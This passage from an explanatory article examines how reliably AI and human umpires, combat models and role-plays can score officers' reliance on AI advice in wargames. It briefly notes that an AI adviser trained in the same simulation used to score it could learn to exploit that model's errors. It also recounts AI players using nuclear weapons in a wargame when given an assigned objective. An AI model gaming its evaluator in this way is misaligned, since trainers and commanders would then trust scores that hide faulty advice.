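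In every game, the players also adopted a condition on releasing future agents. Adoption depends on a running total reaching 60 points, and about 21 rulings per game contributed to that total (190 across all games). Reversing one ruling moves the total only slightly, and reversing another may move it back.

The table covers ten sets of AI rulings, consisting of the first runs of six umpire set-ups and four repeat runs.

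| Finding | Rulings behind it | Games where it happened under the formula | Range under AI umpires | AI runs with a different number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players adopt a condition on future agents | 190 | 9 | 8 to 9 | 1 of 10 |
| Outside investigators gain access | 76 | 3 | 2 to 3 | 3 of 10 |
| Next agents resume the work | 15 | 6 | 6 to 9 | 6 of 10 |
| Investigators name a weakness in the evidence | 11 | 8 | 7 to 8 | 4 of 10 |

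The finding based on 190 rulings changed only once, when Gemini ruled for a second time under the free method. The finding based on 15 rulings changed most, but the pattern in its changes was partly noise. On the first runs, every change was towards more agents resuming the work, which might have suggested that the formula was too strict. When the same four umpires ruled again, the number resuming fell for three of them and rose for the fourth.

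The number of rulings behind a finding is only a rough guide to how often another umpire would change it. The finding that rested on 11 rulings changed less often than the one that rested on 15, perhaps because the umpires gave its key action safer odds or the dice rolls were far from the target. A large number of rulings does little to protect a finding if the total ends close to the threshold or if an umpire's changes all go the same way. Epstein presents the rule as a hypothesis drawn from four findings.

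Differences between umpires matter most for feedback on a single reliance decision. If the officer accepts the advice to cross in the north and is told that the crossing failed, that feedback normally depends on one ruling. A score for a whole course depends on many rulings, but the total can stay steady even when individual marks are wrong, as the 40 reversals show.

### Disagreement within the panel

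The panel of four models from different developers (Opus, Gemini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6) seemed to offer a way to identify doubtful rulings. If the models gave similar odds, the ruling was presumably safe, and if their odds differed widely, a trainer could leave the item out of the score. Epstein predicted that a wide spread would mark the rulings most likely to change.

The spread between the highest and lowest odds was hardly related to whether the panel's result differed from the formula's. The results differed on 9.1% of actions where the spread was less than 15 percentage points, and on 10.5% where it was more than 35 points. The correlation between the spread and a changed result was 0.02.

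Epstein observes that the panel's members disagreed with one another at a fairly constant rate, so the spread did little to distinguish easy cases from hard ones. The use of a median probably contributed too, because one outlying member can greatly widen the spread without changing the ruling. Suppose the four members give the northern crossing odds of 30%, 60%, 64% and 70%. The spread is 40 points and the median is 62%. If they instead give 58%, 60%, 64% and 66%, the spread is only 8 points, but the median is still 62%, so the ruling is the same.

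Chance in the dice rolls also adds noise to the comparison, because each action had one roll and a doubtful ruling counts as changed only if that roll falls between the two target numbers. The narrow group contained just 44 rulings, four of which changed, so a modest relationship could easily have gone unnoticed.

More importantly, the test compared the panel with the formula, not with a second run of the same panel or with another panel. A ruling can differ from the formula and still be one that any panel would make. The result is a good reason not to treat a narrow spread as a guarantee of reliability, but it does not prove that disagreement among umpires is uninformative.

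The panel members gave no other sign of uncertainty. Each reported its confidence in its rulings, and anything below 40% would have counted as "not sure". The lowest confidence reported in 1,511 individual rulings was 56%.

Anyone who repeats the exercise should measure the spread in odds, because the raw difficulty numbers can be misleading. On one action, the four members set difficulties of 14, 11, 17 and 12, with modifiers of 3, 3, 9 and 6. The resulting odds were 50%, 65%, 65% and 75%, so the members who set the highest and lowest difficulties gave the action the same odds.

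### Limits of the experiment

All the umpires were AI systems, and no people ruled on the same actions. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with human experts as wargame players. It found broad overlap, but GPT-4's rate of choosing an action was close to the humans' for only ten of the 21 possible actions. The models are now old and the study didn't test umpiring, but its results are a reason not to assume that a human umpire's repeat rulings would also disagree 15.9% or 13.5% of the time.

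The AI umpires also had less information than a human umpire would. They received a briefing, the action and its arguments, the state of the players' resources and their own earlier rulings in that game. A free umpire at the Naval War College would know the whole game. More information might make an AI umpire's rulings more consistent, or it might give the umpire more reasons to rule differently.

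The evidence comes from one scripted exercise. Much of the text recurs from game to game with different dice, so the 378 actions are weaker evidence than 378 unrelated ones would be. Epstein did not fix the exact model versions, so an update during the six weeks between runs may explain some of the disagreement between them.

He was also testing his own game engine, and his consultancy could profit if these methods became popular. He discloses this. He also discloses that Anthropic's Claude, the model family that includes Opus 5, wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the text under his direction. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed. He offers the rulings and scripts on request but has not released the engine, so for now others can check his calculations more easily than they can repeat the experiment.

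The experiment's main limitation is that it measures whether rulings are stable, not whether they are correct. The games have no answer key, so when the formula and Gemini disagreed about the action with the claimed 60% chance, there was no way to tell which was right. Two wargamers are supposed to rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI rulings, but they have not done so yet. Their rulings would show only whether people agree with the AI umpires, unless there were some other reason to trust the people.

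Umpires can agree and still be wrong if they share an error. Epstein gives one anecdote, from a separate test he built on Australian clinical policy, where the right answers are on record. On one question, eight AI systems gave the same wrong answer, and an AI auditor sided with them against the official document.

### Human umpires

There seems to be no published, controlled study of how often human wargame umpires agree with one another, or with their own earlier rulings. The wider literature is also thin. For *On Benchmarking and Validation in Wargames*, Wilden, Nasim and colleagues searched an academic database in 2022 for work on adjudication and on ways to compare wargames. They found 53 documents from the previous decade and judged 14 relevant. The tools in those 14 were mostly simulations, machine learning and ordinary office software. The search covered one database and is now four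 years old, and Wilden and colleagues note that wargamers often don't publish their results, so an armed force may well have measured agreement without reporting it.

The way large games are run makes it hard even for insiders to measure how often umpires agree. According to Burns and colleagues, Pete Pellegrino told the 2022 Naval War College forum that the experts in his adjudication cell argue over the moves and then send the players one account of what has changed. If three experts thought a crossing would succeed and two thought it would fail, the players would learn only that it succeeded. To measure disagreement, someone would have to record each expert's view before the discussion.

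Pellegrino's talk was about what he called "SME-on-SME violence" (an SME is a subject-matter expert). The term covers the players' complaints about situation reports, mentioned earlier, because the players are experts too. Some of them decide the game is unrealistic and stop taking it seriously.

His account is good evidence that qualified people reach different conclusions, but he doesn't report how often. Some of the disagreements may arise only because players see less of the game than umpires do.

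Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA was more hopeful at the same forum that experts could reach a compromise, though he conceded that Pellegrino's experience might cast doubt on this. Even when experts do compromise, their result does not show what another group would have decided. Will Startin of the Navy Warfare Development Command said that a lead umpire in his games checks that the rulings are fair and that the team can defend them. He wants adjudication to be credible, logical and self-consistent, but two teams could both meet these standards and still send the brigade to opposite banks of the river.

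Umpires are likely to disagree partly because they hear arguments in words and have to turn them into odds. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) recounts two earlier studies of how officers interpret words for probability. In one, officers largely agreed that "probably" means about 75%. In the other, their figures for "probable" averaged 51% but ranged from 10% to 99%. If an intelligence officer says that enemy drones will probably spot the bridging vehicles, two umpires could both accept the statement and still set very different odds.

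*Engagement Simulation A Method of Tactical Team Training* describes field exercises in which trainers used their own subjective judgment to assess performance and casualties. Trainees often complained that the standards were vague and ad hoc, and the casualty assessments added to a sense of unfairness. Conditions also differed each time, so trainers could not easily compare one judgment with another.

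### An analogy from military testing

Military psychologists have measured agreement between raters more carefully. Their work is only an analogy for umpiring, but it gives some idea of how closely people can agree under good conditions.

Allen, a research psychologist at the US Army Research Institute, and her co-authors studied situational judgment tests, which ask people how they would respond to a situation. Raters scored 345 responses using rubrics, which describe what earns each mark. On a five-point scale, 97% of the ratings were within one point of each other.

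That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who chose marks from one to five at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. The intraclass correlation is more informative. It approaches 1 as differences between the responses, rather than between the raters, explain more of the variation in marks. Here it ranged from 0.74 to 0.81 across the scored attributes, which is high by the usual standards for such work. So raters with good rubrics can agree well about written answers.

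An umpire's task is harder in at least two ways. First, a reliance score usually requires a yes or a no, so a difference of one point can change the result. If a plan needs four points to count as sound, raters who give it three and four disagree about whether the officer should have accepted it. Second, the raters compared answers with a rubric, while an umpire has to work out what would have happened. The raters could all agree that a plan deserved a four even if it would have failed.

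Agreement may also be harder to reach in a live exercise. In *Development of a Methodology for Assessing Military Team Processes*, observers used 43 items to rate command teams on ten aspects of teamwork during a training exercise built around a battle simulation. The method measured six of the ten reliably and validly, but agreement between observers remained a problem. The observers could watch the teamwork they were rating, whereas an umpire at the river crossing would have to rule on how an imaginary enemy would react.

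## Do fixed rules and computer models give a firmer result?

With a rulebook or a computer program, the ruling is the same whoever is on duty. But it still depends on the judgment of the people who chose the equations, filled in the tables and decided what to leave out, usually long before the officer at the river received any advice.

### From an order to a loss

Suppose the officer accepts the assistant's advice and orders the brigade across at the northern site. A combat model has to calculate how many soldiers and vehicles would be lost. It typically simulates the battle in short time steps. In each step, the program moves the brigade along its route, works out which enemy units can detect and reach it, and assigns them targets. It then looks up a kill probability, the chance that a given weapon destroys a given target under given conditions. It subtracts the losses, checks whether either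 side should withdraw or send in reserves, and goes on to the next step.

STORM, an American model of whole campaigns on land, at sea and in the air, uses tables of this kind. Charles Starkey of the company Group W presented a wargame version at the Naval War College's 2022 forum. According to Burns and colleagues, players order units to a location, the model usually simulates 12 hours before the next orders, and it can simulate 30 days of ground combat in seconds.

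STORM calculates ground losses with a method from the US Army's analysis centre. A more detailed model first simulates a 48-hour engagement and records what each weapon destroyed and how much ammunition it used. The method reduces this record to coefficients and applies them to other forces. STORM's ground losses therefore depend on the output of another model, and anyone who wants to compare them with real combat has to check that model too.

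### Lanchester's square law

The simplest combat model fits on one line. The engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed it more than a century ago, and MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, sets it out as

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR,

where R and G are the numbers of red and green soldiers still fighting. The letters r and g stand for their effectiveness, meaning how many enemies one soldier puts out of action per unit of time. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. The side with the larger product of effectiveness and squared numbers therefore wins. Numbers count twice because a larger force does more damage and also loses a smaller share of itself to the same enemy fire.

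In MacKay's example, one side has twice as many soldiers and the other side's soldiers are three times as effective. Suppose 2,000 soldiers cross the river against 1,000 dug-in defenders. The attackers' strength is 1 × 2,000², or 4 million, and the defenders' is 3 × 1,000², or 3 million. The attackers win with 1,000 soldiers left, which is the square root of the difference.

But a bridge may carry only half the brigade before the fighting starts. MacKay shows that splitting a force in this way reverses the result. The defenders beat the first 1,000 attackers and have 816 soldiers left, then beat the second 1,000 and have 577 left.

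Lanchester also had a law for unaimed fire, such as shelling an area without seeing the targets. Under this law, a side's strength depends on its numbers, not their square, because a thinly spread force is harder to hit by chance. If both sides occupy equal areas, the attackers' strength is 2,000 and the defenders' is 3,000.

| Assumption | Attackers' strength | Defenders' strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
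| Whole brigade, aimed fire | 4 million | 3 million | Attackers win with 1,000 left |
| Two equal waves, aimed fire | 1 million per wave | 3 million, then 2 million | Defenders win with 577 left |
| Whole brigade, unaimed fire | 2,000 | 3,000 | Defenders win with 333 left |

The soldiers and their effectiveness are the same in all three rows. If the assistant recommended the northern crossing, its advice was right in the first row and probably wrong in the other two. A computer would reproduce each row's result every time.

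### What a random seed fixes

Lanchester's equations don't account for luck, but stochastic models do, by drawing random numbers. Suppose three bridging vehicles drive to the bank under fire, each with an independent 30% chance of being lost, and the crossing needs at least two of them. A model that works with averages records 0.9 vehicles lost, leaving 2.1, so the crossing always succeeds. A stochastic model draws a number for each vehicle. In 21.6% of runs, two or three vehicles are lost and the crossing fails.

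Computers usually calculate their "random" numbers from a starting number called the seed. The same seed, program and inputs produce the same list of numbers, so the same vehicles get hit. If players dispute what happened, the controllers can replay the run exactly.

The 30% chance of a hit could be wrong whatever seed the model uses. If each vehicle's true chance of being hit were 50%, real crossings would fail half the time, but running the model with 1,000 different seeds wouldn't reveal the mistake. The success rate across those runs would almost certainly fall within three or four percentage points of 78.4%, the rate that follows from assuming 30%.

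Using the same seed also doesn't guarantee that both sites get the same luck. If the southern site needs five vehicles, the program works through the list of random numbers differently, and a number that decided what happened to a vehicle in the north may decide something else in the south. A trainer who compares one run of each site is therefore still comparing runs with different luck.

The remedy is to run both sites many times. Computer models have an advantage over human umpires here, because a fast model can play out both sites thousands of times and so estimate the result for the rejected option. That estimate is useful only if the model ranks the two sites correctly.

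Starkey's team has used STORM to test AI advice. In a 30-game tournament, an expert wargamer played against a person who received recommendations from an AI. In the first turn, the expert lost 94 aircraft and the AI-advised player lost one. This result shows only that the advice was good for winning in STORM. STORM can also take orders from software that trains AI agents. If an adviser were trained in the same model that was later used to score its advice, it could learn to exploit the model's mistakes, and the advice and the scores would then share those errors.

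### Combat models against real battles

Checking a model against a battle requires daily strengths and losses for both sides. *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign* (Bracken, 1995) reports that such records are very rare. Analysts long relied on a 1954 study that found Lanchester's square law matched the battle of Iwo Jima. According to a Naval Postgraduate School thesis (Stymfal, 2022), analysts have since widely used the law as the default for large modern battles.

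Two detailed data sets, one on the Ardennes campaign in the winter of 1944–45 and one on the battle of Kursk in 1943, later made harder tests possible. Analyses of the Ardennes data soon conflicted. Bracken analysed ten days of the campaign and favoured the linear law, which describes unaimed fire. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fitted.

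Lucas and Turkes (2004) explain in *Fitting Lanchester equations to the battles of Kursk and Ardennes* that many versions of the equations fit these battles about equally well, so a small change in the fitting method can change which one fits best. None of the basic laws fitted particularly well. They add that the choice of law hardly matters, because with the right coefficients each gives about the same result. This is true after the battle, when the losses are known and can be used to set the coefficients. But an umpire has to set them beforehand, and in the river example the choice of law then decided who won.

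Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010) report in *Putting the art before the force* that the fits were poor. When Lucas and Turkes combined soldiers, tanks and guns into one measure of strength, their equations accounted for about 30% of the variation in losses for the Ardennes and 10% for Kursk (R² of about 0.3 and 0.1), whichever law they used.

A separate study of Kursk by Lucas and Dinges did better by counting only the troops who were actually fighting each day. The linear law reached 0.62 and the square law 0.29. When they also divided the battle into four phases, such as attacking prepared defences and withdrawing, all three laws they tried reached about 0.8, but so did a much simpler method that used only the average losses in each phase. The kind of fighting explained most of the losses, and the equations added little or nothing. A model of the river crossing would therefore need,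 as an input, whether the defenders will be prepared, and the officer and the assistant may disagree about exactly that.

In the Kursk data, Pincombe and colleagues found that a side's losses had no clear connection with the size of the enemy force and were most closely related to the size of its own. Commanders may send more troops where they expect heavier losses, but Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the pattern. Soviet losses closely followed the amount of German small-arms fire multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers, with a correlation of 0.89. But for most of the battle, the amount the Germans fired was unrelated to how many German soldiers were there. These findings come from about two weeks of one battle.

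MacKay is not surprised that the equations fit badly. They describe constant slaughter without tactics, and armies are unlikely to collect good daily figures in those conditions. Battles with good records tend to be a series of smaller fights. He finds the equations useful for making people think about the effects of, say, dividing a force, but of little use for predicting a particular battle. That is a good reason to teach Lanchester's equations, but an umpire needs to predict the outcome of one crossing.

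Modern simulations contain much more than Lanchester's equations, so these tests don't show that STORM or its competitors would fail. But few such models have been tested in a comparable way. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) describes one exercise with the Ardennes data as among the few actual validations that anyone outside the institute had done. The institute, which studies historical combat, has an interest in promoting such work, but others often complain about the lack of validation too.

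### When more troops produce a worse result

A modeller could accept all this and reply that a model only needs to show which of two options is better, not predict losses accurately. Many modellers claim to predict relative results, though few claim to predict absolute ones, according to *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), a journal article based on earlier RAND research. Scoring a reliance decision also requires only a relative result.

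According to the article, a model can make such comparisons only if its results are monotonic, meaning that adding strength to one side never makes that side do worse. Some combat models fail this test.

A small change to the river example shows how this can happen. The 1,000 defenders, still three times as effective, now have 500 soldiers in reserve. A rule in the program sends them in at the start if the attackers outnumber the defenders by two to one or more. With 1,900 attackers, the reserve stays out and the attackers win under the square law. With 2,000 attackers, the reserve joins the battle and the attackers lose. They then need about 2,600 soldiers to win. An attacker with 1,900 soldiers who followed an assistant's advice to send 100 more would therefore lose a battle they would otherwise have won.

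The earlier RAND report, *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa, 1991), studied a simple model in which commanders called for reinforcements depending on how the battle was going. It found that such reversals could be widespread and traced them to mathematical chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow into large differences at the end. It also showed that larger models could have the same problem.

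Real battles may be like this too, because a larger attack can provoke a stronger response. But a real enemy commander is unlikely to hold back at 1,999 attackers and commit everything at 2,000. If the two crossing sites differ slightly in the model, its results may favor one because of an arbitrary threshold rather than anything about the river.

A trainer can check for the problem by changing the inputs slightly and seeing whether the same site still comes out ahead. Replacing the fixed threshold with a random one would also smooth the jump at 2,000. But that adds another assumption, and Lucas (1997) warns in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* that where a modeller adds randomness, and how much, can substantially affect the results.

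### The base of sand

Critics inside the American defence establishment have complained for decades that models have too little evidence behind them. In 1975 John Stockfish of RAND called for a major shift of talent from building models to testing them, as The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) recounts.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reviewed more than 900 technical reports and articles for *Models, Data, And War* (1980). The report describes the scientific understanding of how effective conventional forces are as "relatively primitive". It calls questions such as what forces NATO needs "squishy", because expressing them mathematically only makes them look precise. Two analysts with the same knowledge could build plausible models and reach very different conclusions, and nobody could show which was right. The Defense Department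 replied that its existing organisation and directives managed such studies satisfactorily, but GAO saw a continuing weakness in how the department designed its analyses.

The best-known criticism came from two insiders, a RAND manager and a consultant to the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory. In *The Base of Sand Problem*, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) argued that the Pentagon was relying more and more on models while paying far too little attention to their contents. They wrote that an organisation might accept a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one faster, or because it agreed with the impressions of the most senior officer involved. Highly detailed models often predicted casualty rates far above any in the historical record. When NATO asked in 1989 how few divisions could hold its front, analysts gave answers from 15 to 45 and at first did not mention that they disagreed.

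The examples from officer training bear most directly on scored feedback. Some large exercises divided the map into hexagons and gave each one the average terrain of its area. Officers "learned" that troops could not cross regions that were in fact passable. Other models understated the effect of surprise and rapid manoeuvre, so officers "learned" that attacks fail without a big advantage in numbers. The fixed rules gave consistent results, but they taught officers the wrong lessons. An AI adviser that recommended a feasible route through one of those regions would have looked unreliable, and its trainees would have learned to override it.

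Davis and Blumenthal expected critics to object that many people were already doing good work on these problems. They agreed but stood by their overall assessment. The dispute went on for decades. According to The Dupuy Institute, Alt, Morey and Larimer published an article in *Phalanx* in December 2018, partly to rebut the institute's 2017 restatement of their criticism.

The detailed complaints of 1991 concern models for a war with the Soviet Union, and today's models may not have the same faults. The advice is less dated: Davis and Blumenthal wanted people to use combat models less to get answers and more to organise what they know and explore what they don't. Marking officers right or wrong by a simulation's output goes against that advice, because it treats the output as the answer.

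### One line in a player's briefing

A model with sound equations and good data can still depend on what its designer assumes about the enemy. Davis and Blumenthal complained that major exercises limited Soviet attack speeds to what Western officers thought reasonable, though Soviet plans called for faster attacks. An officer who relied on a warning of a fast attack would have been wrong in the game, whatever the Soviet army could actually do.

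A more recent example involves the enemy's aims. A September 2026 article in War on the Rocks describes a wargame in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-running border dispute. The team tried three versions:

- Both countries set their own goals. They avoided war, although there were demonstrations of nuclear weapons.
- Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance slightly in its favour. Both countries again avoided escalation, this time without demonstrations.
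- Red received an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms. This time the players used nuclear weapons.

The team had expected escalation because a study by Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. Other researchers blame escalation on the models' training texts, which contain a lot about coercion and deterrence. The team's results suggest instead that the players escalated because of their assigned objective.

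The team concedes that "just a few runs each" cannot settle the question. If each version had three runs, even one with a 60% chance of nuclear use per run would show none in all three about 6% of the time. The team's set-up also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, since his players had specified goals and chose from a menu of moves. More runs would help with the small sample but, as the team points out, wouldn't reveal a bias that every copy of the same AI model shares.

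This finding is tentative, but it matters for scoring reliance. Suppose the assistant recommends the northern crossing because it expects the enemy to keep his reserves near the capital. That advice may be right if the designer has told the enemy team to protect the capital, and wrong if the designer has told it to destroy the brigade. If neither the officer nor the assistant has any evidence of the enemy's objective, the officer's score depends on an instruction given only to the enemy team. A trainer could play both versions and use only the questions for which the same crossing is better in both, but that would leave out most of the questions about the enemy's intentions.

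### Simulations that still need people

Large wargames now combine simulation with human judgment. The Naval War College's Global 21, held in 2026 for the US Pacific Fleet, had more than 700 participants and ran for nine 20-hour days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk describe it as the largest and most sophisticated game in the college's history. They explain that a suite of simulation tools called Virtual Wizard helped the umpires decide which ships could find and track which others, but covered only some of the surface vessels.

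The simulation needed details that senior commanders don't normally provide, such as a ship's exact course and speed or the number of missiles in a salvo. The college therefore appointed a few players as Battle Watch officers, who followed the fight minute by minute and made the tactical decisions the model needed, within the limits of the commanders' orders.

This is a sensible division of labour, but it makes individual decisions harder to score. Suppose a commander accepts an assistant's advice to send a group of ships north, and a Battle Watch officer then picks a course that takes them past an enemy submarine. The result reflects both decisions. Compton and colleagues report that several analysts worked during the game to separate the commanders' decisions from the stand-ins'. A fixed random seed wouldn't solve this, because the stand-in could make a different choice on the next run.

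Compton and colleagues also warn that a model can start to shape the game. If the model takes an hour to run, designers may be tempted to fit the turns to that hour. Players may also have to put their decisions into a format the program accepts. An officer who wants to follow the assistant's advice only if the river falls by morning may find no place for that condition on the order form. The form would then record a plain acceptance, and the trainer would score a decision the officer didn't make.

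The US Air Force has moved in the same direction. Its GE 26 wargame, which ended on 27 March 2026, had more than 150 participants and ran for six moves, each representing 24 hours. *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* (Jamison, 2026) relays the Air Force's account that umpires drew on simulations and physics-based models. The game was also the first operational use of WarMatrix, a system that combines data and models, uses AI to speed up analysis, and records decisions with the evidence for them.

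Such a record could be very useful for a reliance course, because it could show what a player decided, when, and which result followed. It would also let a second umpire review the ruling with the same information. But an audit trail only shows how the system reached a result, and it can be complete even when the kill probability the system used is wrong.

### When controllers override the model

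Sometimes the people running an exercise reject what the computer has calculated. Yanoschik (2011), in *Improving Virtual / Constructive Training and Experimentation with Human Adjudication*, describes how this worked in a US Army experiment that year with 496 participants and five linked simulations. He lists several reasons for stepping in:

- The model produces an absurd effect, such as a pistol destroying a tank.
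- It represents something wrongly. One of his examples is a bridge that should let traffic cross a river at normal speed but stops it.
- Linked simulations don't work together, so that an aircraft can detect troops who cannot detect the aircraft.
- The controllers need something to happen for the exercise to achieve its aims.

The first three reasons are about fixing errors, and leaving them in would make the results worse. If the northern crossing failed only because the program treated the bridge as a wall, the officer should not lose marks for it.

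But people are sometimes wrong when they find a result absurd. In another experiment, a player wanted 15 soldiers restored because an enemy had "appeared out of nowhere" and shot them. The enemy side explained that this soldier had spent about four hours creeping into position unseen, so there was a good reason for the model's surprising result.

Yanoschik's procedure takes account of this by having the organisers agree before the event on when an override is allowed and how to carry it out. A player requests an override by filling in a form. The team that decides on the request includes representatives of both sides, a technical expert who knows the model's faults, and an analyst. A recorder logs every decision. In practice, players learned to bypass this process and argue their case directly with the controllers, and many forms were incomplete or made no sense.

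The log also prevents counting errors. If a side loses ten tanks, gets four back through an override and loses those four again, the computer may report 14 losses. A reliance score has the same problem if it includes a failed crossing that the controllers later reversed.

The fourth reason is harder to reconcile with impartiality. Yanoschik insists that controllers must never change results to influence what an analysis finds. Yet he describes a case in which friendly forces destroy an enemy unit through "logical and realistic engagements" and the director brings it back so the exercise can continue. The restored unit may then defeat a plan that had already succeeded. A trainer would have to score the decision on the result before the override, which the log makes possible.

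Honest corrections can bias a score towards the AI even as they reduce the number of errors. Suppose officers accept the assistant's advice on 200 crossings, and the computer model wrongly scores ten of them as failures and another ten as successes. The officers protest about the ten failures, and the controllers correctly reverse eight, but nobody protests about the ten undeserved successes. The number of errors drops from 20 to 12, but ten of the remaining 12 make the advice look better than it was.

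To avoid this, the controllers would have to review successes as well as failures, for instance by checking a random sample of both. They would also have to decide on each override without knowing what the assistant had recommended. Yanoschik suggests studying the opposite policy of never overriding the simulation, whatever state it is in. That would treat every player alike, but the officer whose brigade stopped at a usable bridge would still get a bad mark.

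## Have wargame results matched what later happened?

A trainer who marks an officer down for rejecting the advice to cross in the north has to believe that a real brigade would have done better there. Consistent rulings and careful overrides don't establish this. The obvious check is to compare wargame results with real events. Analysts have done this for combat models, using data from old battles, but few people have tried it for whole wargames.

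### Do wargames claim to predict?

Many wargamers would object to comparing wargame results with later events. Rubel (2006) writes in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that the profession widely accepts that wargames do not predict, although some disagree. Rubel, who chaired the Naval War College's wargaming department, adopts a definition by Peter Perla, a wargamer at CNA, in which events and players' decisions affect each other. Different players could therefore start with the same brigade and river and get a different result.

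Rubel agrees that a game can't forecast a war, but he still sees some predictive value in games. People use them to prepare for decisions, and preparation is pointless unless some choices tend to work out better than others. Knowing which ones do involves some prediction. He calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative", because at best it points to what could happen and what might cause it. A game might indicate that mud on the northern bank could stop the bridging vehicles, but not that it would have stopped them.

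A reliance score needs more than this, namely the right answer about which site was better.

Rubel thinks that if a game strictly follows rules that represent reality well, analysts can usefully work backwards from the outcome to its causes. But he thinks nobody should use freely adjudicated games to find out who would win, because the umpires may have chosen the result to suit the sponsor.

It is also hard to tell whether a particular game was good. Rubel writes that there are no accepted criteria for telling whether a game is fatally flawed, and that organisational politics too often determines how a prominent game is judged. In the Naval War College's Global game of 2000, a small group of experts played the national leadership. The game's directors pressured them to make quick, aggressive decisions, which allowed the American commanders to strike first and win easily. The official conclusion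 was that networks that speed up command are a very good thing. Rubel, who had watched the game, thought the leadership's behaviour was too unrealistic to support that conclusion.

### Judging a game by its design

In 2017 a working group of the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for defence analysts, tried to say what makes a wargame valid. Perla was one of its 17 members. Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, give the group's working definition, which has four conditions:

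- The sponsor's objectives suit a game and drive its design.
- The participants play the game as designed.
- The analysis and the report are honest and complete.
- The sponsor accepts the game as valid.

The group calls these conditions necessary but not sufficient. None of them concerns what would happen in a real war, and a sponsor who likes the result can easily meet the last one.

Half the group studied wargames that deceive their sponsors. They note that nearly all cases of scientific fraud share three risk factors: the researchers think they already know the answer, they are under career pressure, and nobody in their field expects an individual experiment to be exactly repeatable. The group finds all three in wargaming, though it adds that risk factors don't prove deception. It recommends that sponsors neither adjudicate the game nor play their own side, and that an independent board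 review the assumptions, data and adjudication.

Such a board could catch an umpire who used the wrong weapons table, or a scenario in which one side can't lose, but it is less likely to catch a mistaken belief that its members share.

Another approach is to play a simple game many times under controlled conditions, whereas most wargames are played only once. The Naval War College did this in its Scud Hunt experiment, which studied how teams share information. Rubel accepts data from such repeated games as proper statistics, but only for what the players actually do, such as passing messages and making decisions in a command post, because the battle itself is simulated. In a reliance course, repeated games could therefore measure how often officers accept an assistant's advice, but no number of repetitions could show that the advice was right.

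### Real conflicts in disguise

To measure accuracy, a researcher needs real situations and players who don't know the outcomes. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, ran such experiments and reported them in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002).

One of Green's cases was a pay dispute in which nurses had gone on strike. He formed groups of five people, mostly students, with two playing managers, two playing union negotiators and one playing a mediator. They read descriptions of the dispute and their roles, then negotiated, typically for 45 minutes to an hour. If they hadn't settled after 30 minutes, they had to bring in the mediator. Each group then picked the option on a list that matched its decision, and Green counted this as its forecast. The forecasts from 18 of the 22 groups matched the real settlement.

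Other participants read the same material and picked the most likely option without acting anything out, a method Green calls unaided judgement. He also emailed the cases to experts in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He excluded forecasts from people who correctly identified the real case.

In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) added three conflicts and combined the results. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

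| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and owners dispute pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Company bids for a telephone provider | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel maker considers new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
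| Employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses dispute their pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The game theorists did no better than students using unaided judgement, and neither group did much better than chance. Role-players were right twice as often. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and a colleague asked 77 academics, students and practitioners to guess the accuracy of each method, and the median guess was higher for game theorists (50%) than for role-play (40%).

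The Euphrates case is the closest to a wargame. In 1975 Syria began filling a reservoir behind a new dam, which reduced the flow of water into Iraq, and both countries massed troops on the border. The options were that Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water. Nine of the ten role-plays ended with the option that Green scored as right.

Green's role-plays had no umpire, so the result was whatever the players decided their own side would do. His findings therefore bear on whether the enemy commander would send his reserves to the northern bank, but not on whether the bank will carry a bridging vehicle. Students acting out a conflict were right 62% of the time, which is encouraging.

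If a trainer used a single role-play as the umpire, 38% of its rulings would still be wrong on questions like these, which offered three to six options. The most common result across all the role-plays of a conflict was more reliable, and was right for seven of the eight conflicts. But each conflict was role-played at least ten times, and in the 2002 study a role-play needed six people on average. At that rate, a trainer would need about 60 people to answer one question about the enemy's intentions, and the answer could still be wrong, as it was for the Dutch artists' conflict.

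### Objections to Green's experiments

Green added the three new conflicts because critics had suggested that some kinds of conflict suit game theorists better than others. He chose them to resemble conflicts that game theorists had tried to forecast. The game theorists improved to 39%, but role-players got 63% of the same conflicts right.

The original study also included a conflict missing from the table, about a drug company's board and a disputed drug. It was the only conflict on which game theorists beat role-players, by 84% to 76%. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, dropped it because the drug's consumers took no part, so there was no interaction to act out. The reason is sensible, and he had argued a year earlier that role-play works best where the parties interact. But leaving it out cut the game theorists' average from 37% to 28%.

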